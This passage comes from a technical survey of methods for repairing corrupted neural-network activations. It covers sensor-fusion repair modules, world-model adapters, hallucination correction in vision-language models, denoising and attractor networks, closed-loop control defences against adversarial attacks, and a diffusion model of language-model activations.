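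Piórczyński and colleagues dispute the explanation that corrected activations leave the region the language model can read. When they partially repaired tokens by moving them in a straight line toward their own clean values, accuracy did not dip along the way. They suggest that the problem arises when a correction pulls a token toward something other than its own clean value, such as an average.

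Li and colleagues trained on each token's own partner, but a module that cannot predict the partner exactly will return an average of the possible partners. Its output therefore need not lie on the straight line that Piórczyński and colleagues tested, so the two findings are compatible. Piórczyński and colleagues also used only accuracy to infer that the tokens stayed in the readable region.

### Training on the task

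If closeness to the clean activation is an unreliable guide, one can instead train the module to produce correct answers. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that detect cars and other objects using a camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Each sensor has its own encoder, and a fusion module combines the two sets of activations. If the camera image is foggy, the camera's encoder still produces activations of the right shape, and the fusion module uses them as usual.

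Boundary Feature Repair (BFR) corrects the activations just before fusion. On the camera side, it adds $\gamma \odot R(C)$ to each activation map $C$ that the fusion module takes as input. $R$ consists of three small convolutional layers, and the middle layer also uses neighbouring positions. $\gamma$ starts at zero.

The LiDAR side starts from several alternative versions of the activations. In one of the detectors, these come from the raw points, from a panoramic distance image and from a small adapter. If $B_0$ is the original activation at one location and $B_e$ are the alternatives, the output is

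$$B' = B_0 + \gamma \odot \sum_e w_e\,(B_e - B_0).$$

The weights $w_e$ vary by location and initially favour the original activations. In an ablation at severity 2, location-dependent weights gained an average of 1.27 points over 16 corruptions, compared with 1.10 for constant weights, so most of the gain doesn't come from varying the weights by location.

Training uses the detector's ordinary loss, which compares its output with labelled objects. The gradient passes back through the frozen fusion module and detection head but updates only the repair modules. For the main camera experiment, Thai and colleagues corrupted 80% of the training images with a mixture of 12 corruption types at severities 1 to 3.

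The evaluation used two detectors on KITTI-C, a set of driving scenes with 20 corruptions at five severities. The scores are average precision for cars, which combines how many cars the detector finds with how many of its detections are real.

| Detector and repair | Clean | Corrupted | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv-F, no repair | 85.92 | 73.65 | |
| Camera repair | 85.84 | 76.39 | 0.22 |
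| LiDAR repair | 86.17 | 74.48 | 0.07 |
| Both, trained together | 86.02 | 77.01 | 0.27 |
| MVX-Net, no repair | 78.59 | 67.53 | |
| Camera repair | 79.33 | 69.87 | 0.21 |

On Focals Conv-F, the average gain from camera repair came entirely from three of the 20 corruptions. The score rose by 20 points under snow, 20 under rain and 16 under fog, while the changes on the other 17 added up to about −1 point. Under Gaussian camera noise, the score fell slightly, from 81.4 to 80.8, though the same kind of module raised it from 70.5 to 75.3 on MVX-Net. With both repairs together, scores on the other 17 corruptions rose by 0.7 points on average.

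The modules hardly reduced performance on clean data. On MVX-Net, clean performance rose by 0.74 points, so part of the 2.34-point gain on corrupted scenes may come from extra training rather than from repair. In one layer, the correction was 4% of the activation's size on clean images, 16% under Gaussian noise and 19% under impulse noise. Thai and colleagues trained these KITTI modules without penalizing changes to clean camera activations, so the detection loss was apparently enough to keep the correction small on clean images.

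The camera module adds 39,000 weights to Focals Conv-F, which has 47.5 million. The combined version adds about 100,000 weights and increases the processing time per scene from 43.5 to 47 milliseconds.

Results were weaker on a third detector, MoME, which is designed to handle sensor failures. At severity 2 on the nuScenes driving data, the combined repair raised the average score on corrupted data from 62.2 to 63.2 and improved 11 of 21 corruptions, but it lowered the score on clean data by 0.5 points. When the laser scanner covered only part of its normal field of view, the score rose from 48.2 to 50.5. When the scanner's data was missing entirely, the score fell from 42.4 to 42.1. The data-processing inequality implies that a repair map cannot recover information that is absent from its input.

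Thai and colleagues give no separate score for corruptions outside the training mixture, so it is unclear how far the task-trained corrections generalize. RoboFusion-L, a separately trained detector, scores 81.7 on corrupted scenes in KITTI-C, higher than any of the repaired detectors, so replacing the detector, where possible, could improve results more than repairing it.

### Correcting predictions after the physics changes

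Residual corrections can also help when the input is clean but the world behaves differently than it did in training. A latent world model predicts the activations that a robot's next camera images will produce if the robot takes a given action. To plan, the robot tries many actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted activations are closest to those of a picture of the goal. If the box it is pushing has become heavier on one side, the predictions are wrong even though the images are clear.

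*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) corrects a frozen world model in two places. Small adapters go inside every block of the predictor, and another small network adds a correction to the predicted activation. Both start at zero, and together they add 29.2 million weights, about 4.5% of the predictor's size. They are trained to match the activation of the next real image, so the robot gathers its own paired data by acting. All the training data came from three attempts at the task, which provided 24 frames on the real robot and 75 in simulation.

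The table shows the percentage of pushes that succeeded after a hidden weight moved the box's centre of mass or a cloth under half of the track changed the friction.

| Method | Simulation, weight | Real robot, weight | Real robot, cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Low-rank correction inside the predictor | 32.7 | 30.0 | 66.7 |
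| Adapters inside only | 18.0 | – | – |
| Correction of the output only | 24.0 | – | – |
| Both places | 56.7 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Before the change, the frozen model succeeded 85.3% of the time in simulation and 86.7% on the robot. Each robot figure comes from only 30 runs, and the combined method's simulation results had a standard deviation of 13 points across three training runs. The exact sizes of the differences are therefore uncertain, but the advantage of correcting both places is large enough to take seriously.

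The correction hurts performance when the physics returns to normal. An adapter that reached 72% with the shifted weight reached only 54% on the original task, compared with 85.3% for the frozen model. The training loss does not penalize changing predictions that were already right, and no gate controls when the adapter acts. An operator could switch the adapter off, but would have to know when. Adapters trained in simulation also failed completely on the real robot.

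### Clean activations or the task?

Suliga and colleagues' experiment is also relevant to the choice of training target. They trained another adapter in the same way on the original task and tested it with the shifted weight. It reduced prediction error 95% as much as the properly trained adapter for the side camera and 72% as much for the wrist camera. Yet the robot succeeded in only 6% of its attempts with this adapter, compared with 72% with the properly trained one.

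One possible reason is that the planner uses predictions only to rank actions. A correction that improves the predictions for all actions in the same way can remove much of the error without changing the ranking. Similarly, subtracting one vector in NEO rotated the embeddings by a large angle but changed few classifications.

Training a module to match clean activations can prioritise large errors over errors that affect the answer. This problem is worse for a small module because it can't correct everything. Suppose one coordinate is off by 5 but has no effect on the answer, while another is off by 1 and determines it. If the module can fix only one, training on clean activations favours the first, since fixing it removes 25 of the 26 units of squared error, while training on the task favours the second.

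The argument for the task loss is therefore good, but there is little direct evidence for it. Thai and colleagues never trained the same BFR module toward clean activations, so their results show that the task loss works but not that it works better than matching clean activations. Li and colleagues' experiments are evidence against using squared distance alone, but they addressed the problem by adding a second loss based on activations, not answers. Drift-TTA's large gains came from a loss that combines clean activations with the network's clean-image scores. The joint tuning in the embedding attack described earlier does favour the task loss, but it is imperfect evidence.

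Training a module to match clean activations requires no labels, provides hundreds of target values per example instead of one answer, and doesn't tie the repaired activation to one task. Clean activations are probably the better target when the corrupted activation nearly determines the clean one, or when averaging has already removed the unpredictable detail. When much of the detail is unpredictable and labels are available, the task loss seems safer, though a module trained for one task may discard information that another task needs.

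### Repair when the input was never corrupted

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, even when the picture is clean. This fault, called object hallucination, arises inside the model, so there is no cleaner version of the input to supply a target for the correction. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's hidden states on accurate descriptions as the target. Its method, ResOT, computes the correction with a formula instead of training a module.

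One repair method uses 5,000 images, each paired with an accurate description and one that mentions absent objects. It runs the model on both versions and stores the hidden state at the last word in selected layers. It then finds the main directions in which each set of states varies, and removes from the hallucinated set's directions any component that lies in the span of the accurate set's directions. The strongest remaining directions form a small subspace, and the repair changes the hidden state only within that subspace.

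Within this subspace, they fit one Gaussian to the accurate states and another to the hallucinated ones. The correction moves a state $z$ toward

$$T(z) = \mu_F + A(z-\mu_H),$$

where $\mu_F$ and $\mu_H$ are the accurate and hallucinated means. The matrix $A$ comes from the two covariances, and it gives the map that matches them with the least movement. Earlier methods set such components to zero instead. Zhao and colleagues prove that this cannot reproduce the accurate distribution if accurate states also vary in those directions.

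A gate controls how far each state moves. It approaches 1 when the state is much more likely under the hallucinated Gaussian than under the accurate one. In a one-dimensional example where accurate states have mean 0, hallucinated states have mean 2, and both have variance 1, the map subtracts 2. A state at 2 has a gate value of 0.88 and moves to 0.24, while a state at 0 has a gate value of 0.12 and moves to −0.24. Without the gate, the state at 0 would have moved to −2. The gate prevents most of this unwanted shift, but some remains because the two distributions overlap.

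Across three models, ResOT lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object by 14–47% relative to the original rate. BLEU-1 scores rose by a relative 28% on average. BLEU-1 measures the share of a caption's words that also occur in human captions, with a penalty for very short captions. Scores on MME, a general test of image understanding, rose by 6%. With ResOT, LLaVA-1.5 generated text at 81% of its original speed.

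The first two numbers can also improve just because captions get shorter, since a short caption has fewer chances to mention an absent object and is closer in length to the human ones. This doesn't affect the gain on MME, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. ResOT estimates its map at the end of finished descriptions but applies it at every word the model generates. The improvement suggests that the map still works during generation, but not that the repaired states match those the model would have had without the mistake.

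## How can a repair be learned from clean activations alone?

Most of the trained modules in the last section needed examples of corrupted inputs, but an operator often can't predict which corruptions a network will encounter. Clean activations are much easier to get, since running the training data through the network produces them at every layer. A repair method can use them to learn the activation manifold, the region where activations from ordinary inputs lie, and move any activation outside that region back toward it.

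Learning a repair from clean activations alone assumes that corruption pushes activations off the clean manifold, and that the point on the manifold nearest each corrupted activation is close to the original activation.

### Denoising as a step toward likelier activations

The standard tool is a denoising autoencoder. Take a clean activation $h$, add Gaussian noise $n$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to every coordinate, and train a network $r$ to recover $h$ by minimising

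$$\mathbb E\,\|r(h+n)-h\|^2.$$

This is paired training with artificial noise in place of the unknown corruption. As with any repair trained on squared error, the best possible $r$ maps a noisy activation $x$ to the conditional mean $\mathbb E[h\mid x]$.

For Gaussian noise, the conditional mean also reveals the shape of the distribution. Let $p$ be the density of clean activations and $p_\sigma$ the density after adding noise. The value $p_\sigma(x)$ is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each clean activation $h$. Differentiating a bump multiplies it by $(h-x)/\sigma^2$, so

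$$\nabla p_\sigma(x) = p_\sigma(x)\,\frac{\mathbb E[h\mid x]-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x)-x = \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x).$$

The gradient of the log density points in the direction where the density rises fastest, so the denoiser moves each activation toward more likely ones. As the noise shrinks, $p_\sigma$ approaches $p$, and $(r(x)-x)/\sigma^2$ approaches $\nabla\log p(x)$. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) use this limiting form of the identity in *Fortified Networks* and credit it to Alain, Bengio and Rifai (2012).

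A simple check uses a Gaussian coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, whose log density has gradient $-x$ at $x$. With noise of variance 0.01, the best denoiser divides $x$ by 1.01, which changes it by about $-0.0099x$. Dividing this change by the noise variance gives about $-0.99x$, close to the true gradient.

### Why the guidance fails far from the data

The identity holds for a perfect denoiser, but a trained denoiser is accurate only where it had training examples. Lamb and colleagues note that the result may not hold far from the manifold, because training rarely samples points there.

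In the earlier example, one coordinate is near −1 for cats and near +1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each class. A denoiser trained with noise of standard deviation 0.1 works as intended near the clusters, moving a value of 0.7 to about 0.76, slightly closer to the dog centre. If a corruption adds 5, a typical cat has the value 4. The noisy training values have a standard deviation of only about 0.22 around each centre, so 4 is more than 13 standard deviations from the nearest one. The training loss did not constrain the denoiser's output there, so the denoiser could move the value in either direction.

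Training with larger noise lets the denoiser correct activations farther from the clean data, but it also blurs the density the denoiser follows. With noise of standard deviation 1, $p_\sigma$ has a single peak at 0, halfway between cats and dogs, and the best denoiser moves a typical dog from 1 to about 0.75. Practitioners therefore mix small and large noise, and a diffusion model is a single denoiser trained for many noise levels.

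Better training would not fix the cat at 4, however. The density rises toward +1, so even a perfect denoiser would give the cat an activation typical of a dog. A denoiser can learn from the clean distribution which activations are normal, but not which of them a corrupted activation came from. Subtracting the shift shared by a balanced batch, as the statistics-matching methods do, would easily fix this case.

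### Denoisers between the layers

Lamb and colleagues built denoising autoencoders into image classifiers to defend them against adversarial perturbations. At a chosen layer $k$, the activation $h_k$ gives way to

$$D_k(E_k(h_k+n_k)),$$

where the encoder $E_k$ and decoder $D_k$ form a small autoencoder with one hidden layer, and $n_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise.

They argue that hidden layers are a better place for the repair than the input, because clean activations have a simpler structure there. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they measured how much worse an autoencoder reconstructed attacked images than clean ones. The difference stayed clear in the hidden layers even with small autoencoders, but at the input it faded quickly as the autoencoder shrank.

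A denoiser can also be placed too late in the network. By a late layer, an attack may already have produced an activation that is normal for the wrong class. A denoiser on the final class probabilities, for example, could detect only unusual combinations of probabilities. Lamb and colleagues therefore recommend denoisers at several depths.

The training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_c(y)+\mathcal L_c(\tilde y)+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\sum_k\mathcal L_{\text{rec},k}+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\sum_k\mathcal L_{\text{adv},k}.$$

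$\mathcal L_c(y)$ is the classification loss on clean images, and $\mathcal L_c(\tilde y)$ is the same loss on attacked images. Training on attacked images is called adversarial training. $\mathcal L_{\text{rec},k}$ is the denoising loss given earlier, applied to clean activations. $\mathcal L_{\text{adv},k}$ trains the autoencoder to recover the clean image's activation from the attacked image's activation.

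So the full method does not learn from clean activations alone, because its last term is paired training on the same kind of attack that the test uses. Training also adjusts all the network's weights along with the autoencoders.

The effect of the paired term is clear from results on MNIST. The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by a fixed amount, here 0.3, in the direction that raises the network's loss.

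| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 96.36% |
| With a denoiser, without $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ | 96.46% |
| With a denoiser and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ | 97.69% |
| Adversarial training only, leaky ReLUs throughout | 99.2% |

Denoising clean activations added 0.1 points, and nearly all of the rest of the gain came from the paired term. The last row, which Lamb and colleagues mention in a caption, is more damaging to the case for denoising. The plain network beat every version with a denoiser when they replaced its ReLUs with leaky ones, which let a fraction of each negative value through. They conclude that their own baselines and earlier published ones were too weak.

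On CIFAR-10, the full method raised accuracy under a weaker FGSM attack from 79.3% to 81.8%. An autoencoder at the input, trained with a loss on the hidden activations, reached only 79.8%, which supports repairing hidden layers instead of the input. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the method improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

### Attractor networks

A year later, *State-Reification Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a hidden state after each. Errors in the state can build up over a long sequence, so cleaning the state after every step could be especially useful.

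The cleaning is done here by an attractor network, which resembles a denoising autoencoder whose hidden units also feed back into one another. It runs repeatedly on the same input until its values settle. A version with one unit could start at $a=0$ and repeat

$$a \leftarrow \tanh(2a + x/2),$$

where $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An input of 0.3 settles at about 0.97, and an input of 0.8 at about 0.98. Negative inputs settle near the corresponding negative values. The network thus turns a range of inputs into almost the same two outputs, and small errors in the input nearly vanish.

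Larger networks of this kind don't always settle. Lamb and colleagues rely on a proof by Koiran (1994), which requires symmetric connections between units, no negative connection from a unit to itself, and a bounded, increasing nonlinearity such as $\tanh$. Under these conditions, the network approaches either a fixed point or a cycle between two states.

One of their tasks was parity, in which the network reads ten binary digits and reports whether the number of ones is odd. An ideal network needs only two states, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count, so the task suits an attractor network well. They trained the attractor part to remove Gaussian noise from hidden states, and trained all the weights on the task. The training set contained 256 of the 1,024 possible sequences.

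The tests added random amounts between −0.1 and 0.1 to the digits of the training sequences. The network with the denoising loss made fewer errors than a plain recurrent network, although training had included no input noise. It also made fewer errors than a network with the same extra units but no denoising loss, so the benefit didn't come from size alone. Each comparison used 100 training runs.

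This is better evidence for learning from clean activations than the 2018 results, since the method improved robustness without any examples of the test corruption. It also improved accuracy on new, clean sequences. On a task that required recognising symmetric strings, it cut errors by up to 70%. On a task that required reporting whether a sequence had more ones than zeros, the advantage disappeared when the new sequences were long. That task needs a separate state for every possible count, and a repair that merges nearby states could erase the count.

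For images, Lamb and colleagues returned to ordinary denoising autoencoders and adversarial training. They tested on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small FGSM-like steps. Under a 200-step attack, a plain convolutional network with denoisers reached 41.5% accuracy, compared with 32.2% for a network of equal size without them. In two stronger residual networks, the gains were only 1.3 and 0.8 points.

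Reconstruction error can also serve as a warning signal. When a language model generated text from its own earlier output, the reconstruction error of its hidden states was 3% higher than on real text after 50 characters, 12% higher after 180 and 34% higher after 300. An operator could correct only activations with unusually high reconstruction error.

### Correcting all layers together

A denoiser at one layer is not designed around how its correction affects later layers. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) choose the corrections at all layers jointly. Their method comes from control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system such as an aircraft. They treat the network's layers as moments in time and the activations as the system's state at each moment.

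Their method leaves the trained network frozen. For each layer $t$, they fit a function $\mathcal E_t$ that maps any activation to a nearby point on that layer's clean manifold. It can be an autoencoder, or a projection onto the directions in which clean activations vary most. The distance $\|\mathcal E_t(x_t)-x_t\|$ then measures how unusual an activation is. For each new input, the method looks for corrections $u_t$ that minimise

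$$\sum_t \Big(\text{squared distance of } x_t+u_t \text{ from the manifold} + c\,\|u_t\|^2\Big).$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily large corrections are penalized. A correction at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so the best correction at each layer depends on the corrections at the others. No term measures whether the final answer is right, because the label is unknown.

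### One linear layer

For a single layer whose manifold is a flat subspace, the best correction has a simple formula. Let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace and $Q = I-P$ the part left over. The cost is

$$\tfrac12\|Q(x+u)\|^2+\tfrac c2\|u\|^2.$$

Setting its gradient to zero gives $Q(x+u)+cu=0$, because $Q$ is a projection and applying it twice changes nothing. Now split this equation into two directions. Along the subspace, $Q$ contributes nothing, so $cu=0$ and there is no correction. Away from the subspace, $Qx+u+cu=0$. Together these give

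$$u=-\frac{Qx}{1+c}.$$

The correction is minus the off-subspace part, divided by $1+c$. (With $c=0$, movement along the subspace is free and the equation leaves it undetermined, so the natural choice is not to move.)

Suppose clean activations lie on the line $y=0$ and the corrupted activation is (3, 1). Its off-subspace part is (0, 1). With $c=0$, the correction is (0, −1) and the result is (3, 0), which is on the line. With $c=1$, the correction is (0, −0.5) and the result is (3, 0.5). The total objective is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 for either no correction or a full one.

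This version applies the same linear map to every input. The method does more than apply a fixed linear map only when the manifolds are curved or the layers are nonlinear.

### Shifts along the manifold

If the clean activation was (2, 0) and corruption moved it to (3, 0), the off-subspace part is zero, so the method leaves the activation unchanged for any value of $c$. If corruption moved it to (3, 1) instead, the full correction returns (3, 0), which is still 1 away from the clean activation. The method removes only the part of the shift that leaves the subspace.

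A corruption that removes detail can be even harder to detect. Suppose clean activations lie close to the line $y=0$ and their small $y$ values carry fine detail. A corruption that sets every $y$ to zero puts the activations exactly on the line, so they look more typical than the clean ones. Blur may have a similar effect, since it removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure.

In a nonlinear network, a shift that is invisible at one layer may become visible later. Suppose clean activations lie on the line $y=0$ but only between $x=0$ and $x=2$, and the next layer computes $(x, \text{ReLU}(x-2))$. Clean activations stay on the line at the next layer, but the corrupted activation $(3, 0)$ moves off it to $(3, 1)$.

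Joint control can use this. With $c=1$, the optimal pair of corrections moves the first activation from (3, 0) to about (2.67, 0), even though (3, 0) was already on its layer's line. The next layer computes (2.67, 0.67), which its correction moves to (2.67, 0.33). Correcting the layers one at a time would have left the first activation at (3, 0).

A shift from 1 to 2 would still go undetected. The corrupted activation then matches one that some clean input produces, so every later layer computes exactly what it would for that input. More layers or a better model of the manifold can't help detect the shift.

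Chen and colleagues tested an attack that searches along a learned image manifold, so its changes should be undetectable at the input. They found that it moved activations off each layer's manifold by zero at the input and by 0.01 to 0.06 at the four later sites. They attribute the later shifts to imperfect manifold models and to hidden layers that amplify the change. Control raised accuracy under this attack from 24% to 79%. Such on-manifold attacks may therefore be detectable in practice, but only if they change the later activations in an unusual way.

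### Solving for the corrections

Nonlinear networks have no formula for the best corrections, so Chen and colleagues find them by repeated adjustment. The procedure comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that the best controls must satisfy:

1. Start with every correction at zero.
2. Run the network forward and measure how far each activation is from its manifold.
3. Work backward from the last layer, calculating how a small change to each activation would alter the cost at the later layers.
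4. Adjust every correction slightly to lower the total cost, then return to step 2.

These calculations are almost the same as in ordinary training, but they change the corrections for the current input instead of the weights. Each round takes about as much computation as one training step. Chen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 rounds and kept the number that performed best, so their results may be somewhat better than they would be in deployment.

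Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, speed this up by starting from each layer's own projection instead of zero. They also update each layer's correction ten times on the way back through the network before moving to the previous layer. Three rounds were enough in their experiments. But each update evaluates the layer again, so a prediction still takes many times the computation of an ordinary forward pass.

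### How much error remains

Suppose the input perturbation consists of a part $z^\perp$ off the manifold and a part $z^\parallel$ along it. For a network of linear layers that preserve lengths, Chen and colleagues prove that applying the one-layer formula at each step leaves a squared error of

$$\alpha^{2t}\|z^\perp\|^2+\|z^\parallel\|^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{c}{1+c},$$

after $t$ layers. With $c=1$, each layer halves the off-manifold part. If both parts start with length 1, the squared error falls from 2 to about 1.02 after three layers, but it can never fall below 1.

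The 2022 paper extends the result to nonlinear networks. With $c=0$, the bound simplifies to

$$\text{error}\le\|\theta_t\cdots\theta_0\|\,\|z^\parallel\|+C_t\,\epsilon^2,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the matrix of slopes of layer $t$ at the clean activation, $\epsilon$ is the size of the perturbation, and $C_t$ depends on how sharply the layers and manifolds curve. The first term again contains only the part along the manifold. The second is the price of treating curved functions as straight.

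The assumptions are demanding. Clean activations must lie exactly on known, smooth manifolds, and every layer must have a bounded second derivative. A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the theorem does not cover ordinary residual networks. The perturbation must also satisfy $\epsilon^2\le 1/C$, where $C$ is the value of this constant for the whole network. $C$ contains a product over layers, so it can grow quickly with depth. If each factor is 2, the product over 19 layers exceeds 500,000. The bound explains which errors the method can remove, but it is probably little help in predicting how large the error will be in a deep network.

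### Results against attacks

The 2021 experiments used a 20-layer residual network trained normally on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Cells with two numbers give results for attack budgets of 2 and 8, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

| Correction | Clean | On-manifold attack | FGSM | PGD | CW |
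|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 24 / 1 | 21 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| Linear, each layer separately | 92 | 68 / 64 | 29 / 10 | 4 / 0 | 51 / 49 |
| Linear, all layers together | 88 | 79 / 78 | 56 / 20 | 50 / 11 | 75 / 76 |
| Autoencoders, all layers together | 89 | 82 / 81 | 56 / 12 | 50 / 2 | 79 / 79 |

Choosing the corrections jointly improved accuracy substantially, most of all under weak PGD attacks, but little of the benefit remained under the strongest PGD attack. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by four points, because a simplified manifold leaves out some detail that the classifier uses. Results under CW were steady, perhaps because that attack moves images only just across the decision boundary, where a modest correction can bring them back.

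In 2022, Chen and colleagues used AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and limits either the largest change to any pixel ($\ell_\infty$), the Euclidean size of the change ($\ell_2$) or the sum of all pixel changes ($\ell_1$). Each cell shows accuracy before and after adding control.

| Network and data | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.7 → 92.8 | 0 → 63.9 | 0 → 82.1 | 0 → 75.8 |
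| ResNet-18 with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 → 87.5 | 48.7 → 66.6 | 58.8 → 79.9 | 9.9 → 42.9 |
| Wide ResNet-28 with adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 57.0 → 56.8 | 25.0 → 30.8 | 29.5 → 39.2 | 3.2 → 16.4 |
| EfficientNet-b0, Tiny-ImageNet | 57.7 → 59.9 | 0.2 → 46.1 | 1.7 → 49.9 | 5.9 → 50.4 |

For the normally trained ResNet-18, the recovered fraction under the $\ell_2$ attack is 0.87. But in all these tests the attacker knew the network but not the control, so the perturbations were designed for the network without control. When the attacker knew both, control improved accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.05 to 0.65 points, even with autoencoders trained on attacked images.

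Some of the gain may also come from extra training instead of repair. The 2022 autoencoders were trained only on clean images, but their loss included classification error as well as reconstruction error. This could explain why the adversarially trained ResNet-18 gained five points of accuracy on clean images, which had no corruption to repair.

All five CIFAR-10 networks tested used the same set of autoencoders. Separately trained networks usually arrange their hidden activations differently, so the autoencoder at the input may have produced much of the repair. In that case, the method is closer to input cleaning than its design suggests.

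These tests also don't establish how well the method handles fog, blur or a new camera. Chen and colleagues expect adversarial perturbations to lie mostly off the manifold, which is the favourable case for the method. Natural corruptions may move activations much further along the manifold.

### When the manifold model is wrong

Chen and colleagues warn that control can cause wrong predictions if the manifold models are inaccurate. When they repeated the ResNet-18 test on CIFAR-10 with a less suitable network as the manifold model, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 40.3% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and from 92.8% to 83.0% on clean images. The repair therefore caused an error on roughly one clean image in nine. They suggest that gains are smaller on CIFAR-100 for a similar reason, since a manifold that must separate 100 classes is harder to learn.

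An autoencoder may also move an activation that is already on the manifold, whereas projection onto a flat subspace leaves points on that subspace unchanged. The measured distance to the manifold then partly reflects the autoencoder's own error.

Chen and colleagues observed that penalizing corrections more heavily reduces the harm from a poor model, though they could not justify this theoretically. The linear case suggests why. Suppose clean activations lie on the line $y=0.2$, but the model places them on $y=0$. With $c=0$, the method moves a clean activation from (3, 0.2) to (3, 0), an error of 0.2. With $c=1$, it moves the activation only halfway, and the error is 0.1. But for a corrupted activation at (3, 1.2), the error is 0.2 with $c=0$ and 0.4 with $c=1$. A larger $c$ reduces the harm a faulty model does to clean inputs but leaves more of the corruption in place, so the best setting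 depends on how common and severe the corruptions are.

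## Can a diffusion model of activations repair a language model's hidden states?

The control methods in the last section depended on an accurate model of clean activations, and a less suitable model did noticeable harm. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a far larger model of this kind on a billion activations from a language model. They used this diffusion model, called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), to repair activations that steering had pushed off the manifold.

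### Learning the distribution

A transformer keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Luo and colleagues ran web text through Llama1B and Llama8B, language models with one and eight billion parameters, and recorded the residual stream at a middle layer. GLP models each token's vector without using neighbouring tokens.

The training method is flow matching. After standardising every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, they take a clean activation $z_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and a random level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

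$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the activation to the noise, with constant velocity $\epsilon - z_0$. A network $\hat u$ receives only $z_t$ and $t$, and learns to predict that velocity by minimising

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat u(z_t,t)-(\epsilon-z_0)\|^2.$$

This is a denoising autoencoder's task in another form. Since $z_t - t(\epsilon - z_0) = z_0$, subtracting $t$ times the predicted velocity gives an estimate of the clean activation. The best estimate is again the conditional mean, which may not look like any real activation. GLP therefore doesn't jump there in one go. It lowers the noise level slightly, from $t$ to $t'$, with the update

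$$z_{t'} = z_t + \hat u(z_t,t)\,(t'-t),$$

and then predicts a new velocity from the new position. Many small steps can lead to one plausible activation instead of the average of several.

### The repair procedure

To repair an activation, GLP starts this process partway:

1. Standardise the damaged activation with the stored means and spreads.
2. Mix it with fresh noise up to a start level $s$, which gives $(1-s)x + s\epsilon$. Luo and colleagues use $s = 0.5$.
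3. Denoise through 20 evenly spaced noise levels from $s$ down to 0.
4. Restore the original scale and pass the result to the next layer.

Adding noise to a damaged activation brings it back into the range the denoiser was trained on. In the last section's example, a corrupted cat had the value 4, while clean dogs lay around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the cat was 15 standard deviations away. At noise level 0.5, the dog cluster is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.51, and the cat lies around 2, only about three standard deviations away. The denoiser's guidance is more reliable there, although it still turns the cat into a dog.

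The start level controls how much the repair can change. For Gaussian data, the perfect velocity has a formula, so the effect is easy to calculate. Along a direction in which clean activations have variance $v$, a perfect GLP turns a value $x$ into

$$\frac{\sqrt v}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2v+s^2}}\,\big((1-s)\,x+s\,\epsilon\big).$$

Standardised data can have a wide direction with variance 25 and a narrow one with variance 0.01, because some combinations of correlated coordinates vary a lot and others hardly vary at all.

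| Start level | Shift kept, wide direction | Random error added, wide direction | Shift kept, narrow direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.98 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 3.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 5 | 0% |

At level 0.5, the repair removes 90% of a shift in the narrow direction, where a large value is a sign of damage, and keeps nearly all of a shift in the wide direction. It also adds a random error whose standard deviation is about a fifth of the normal spread in the wide direction. Higher levels correct more but also replace more of the original content, and level 1 replaces all of it.

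Clean activations also differ along the narrow direction, by about 0.1, and at level 0.5 the repair replaces almost all of that difference with a random draw. If a later layer uses that difference, the repair removes useful information. Luo and colleagues suggest that giving GLP the activation from before the noise was added as an extra input could reduce such losses.

Repairing one token also takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model's own pass over it, because the GLP for Llama8B has 3.4 billion parameters and 20 noise levels require 19 updates.

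### How close the model comes to real activations

Nobody can judge an activation by eye, so Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to compare 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones. This metric fits a Gaussian to each set and measures the distance between them. Luo and colleagues also scored a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The SAE had an easier task because it started from real activations, while GLP started from pure noise.

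| Compared with real activations | Llama1B | Llama8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

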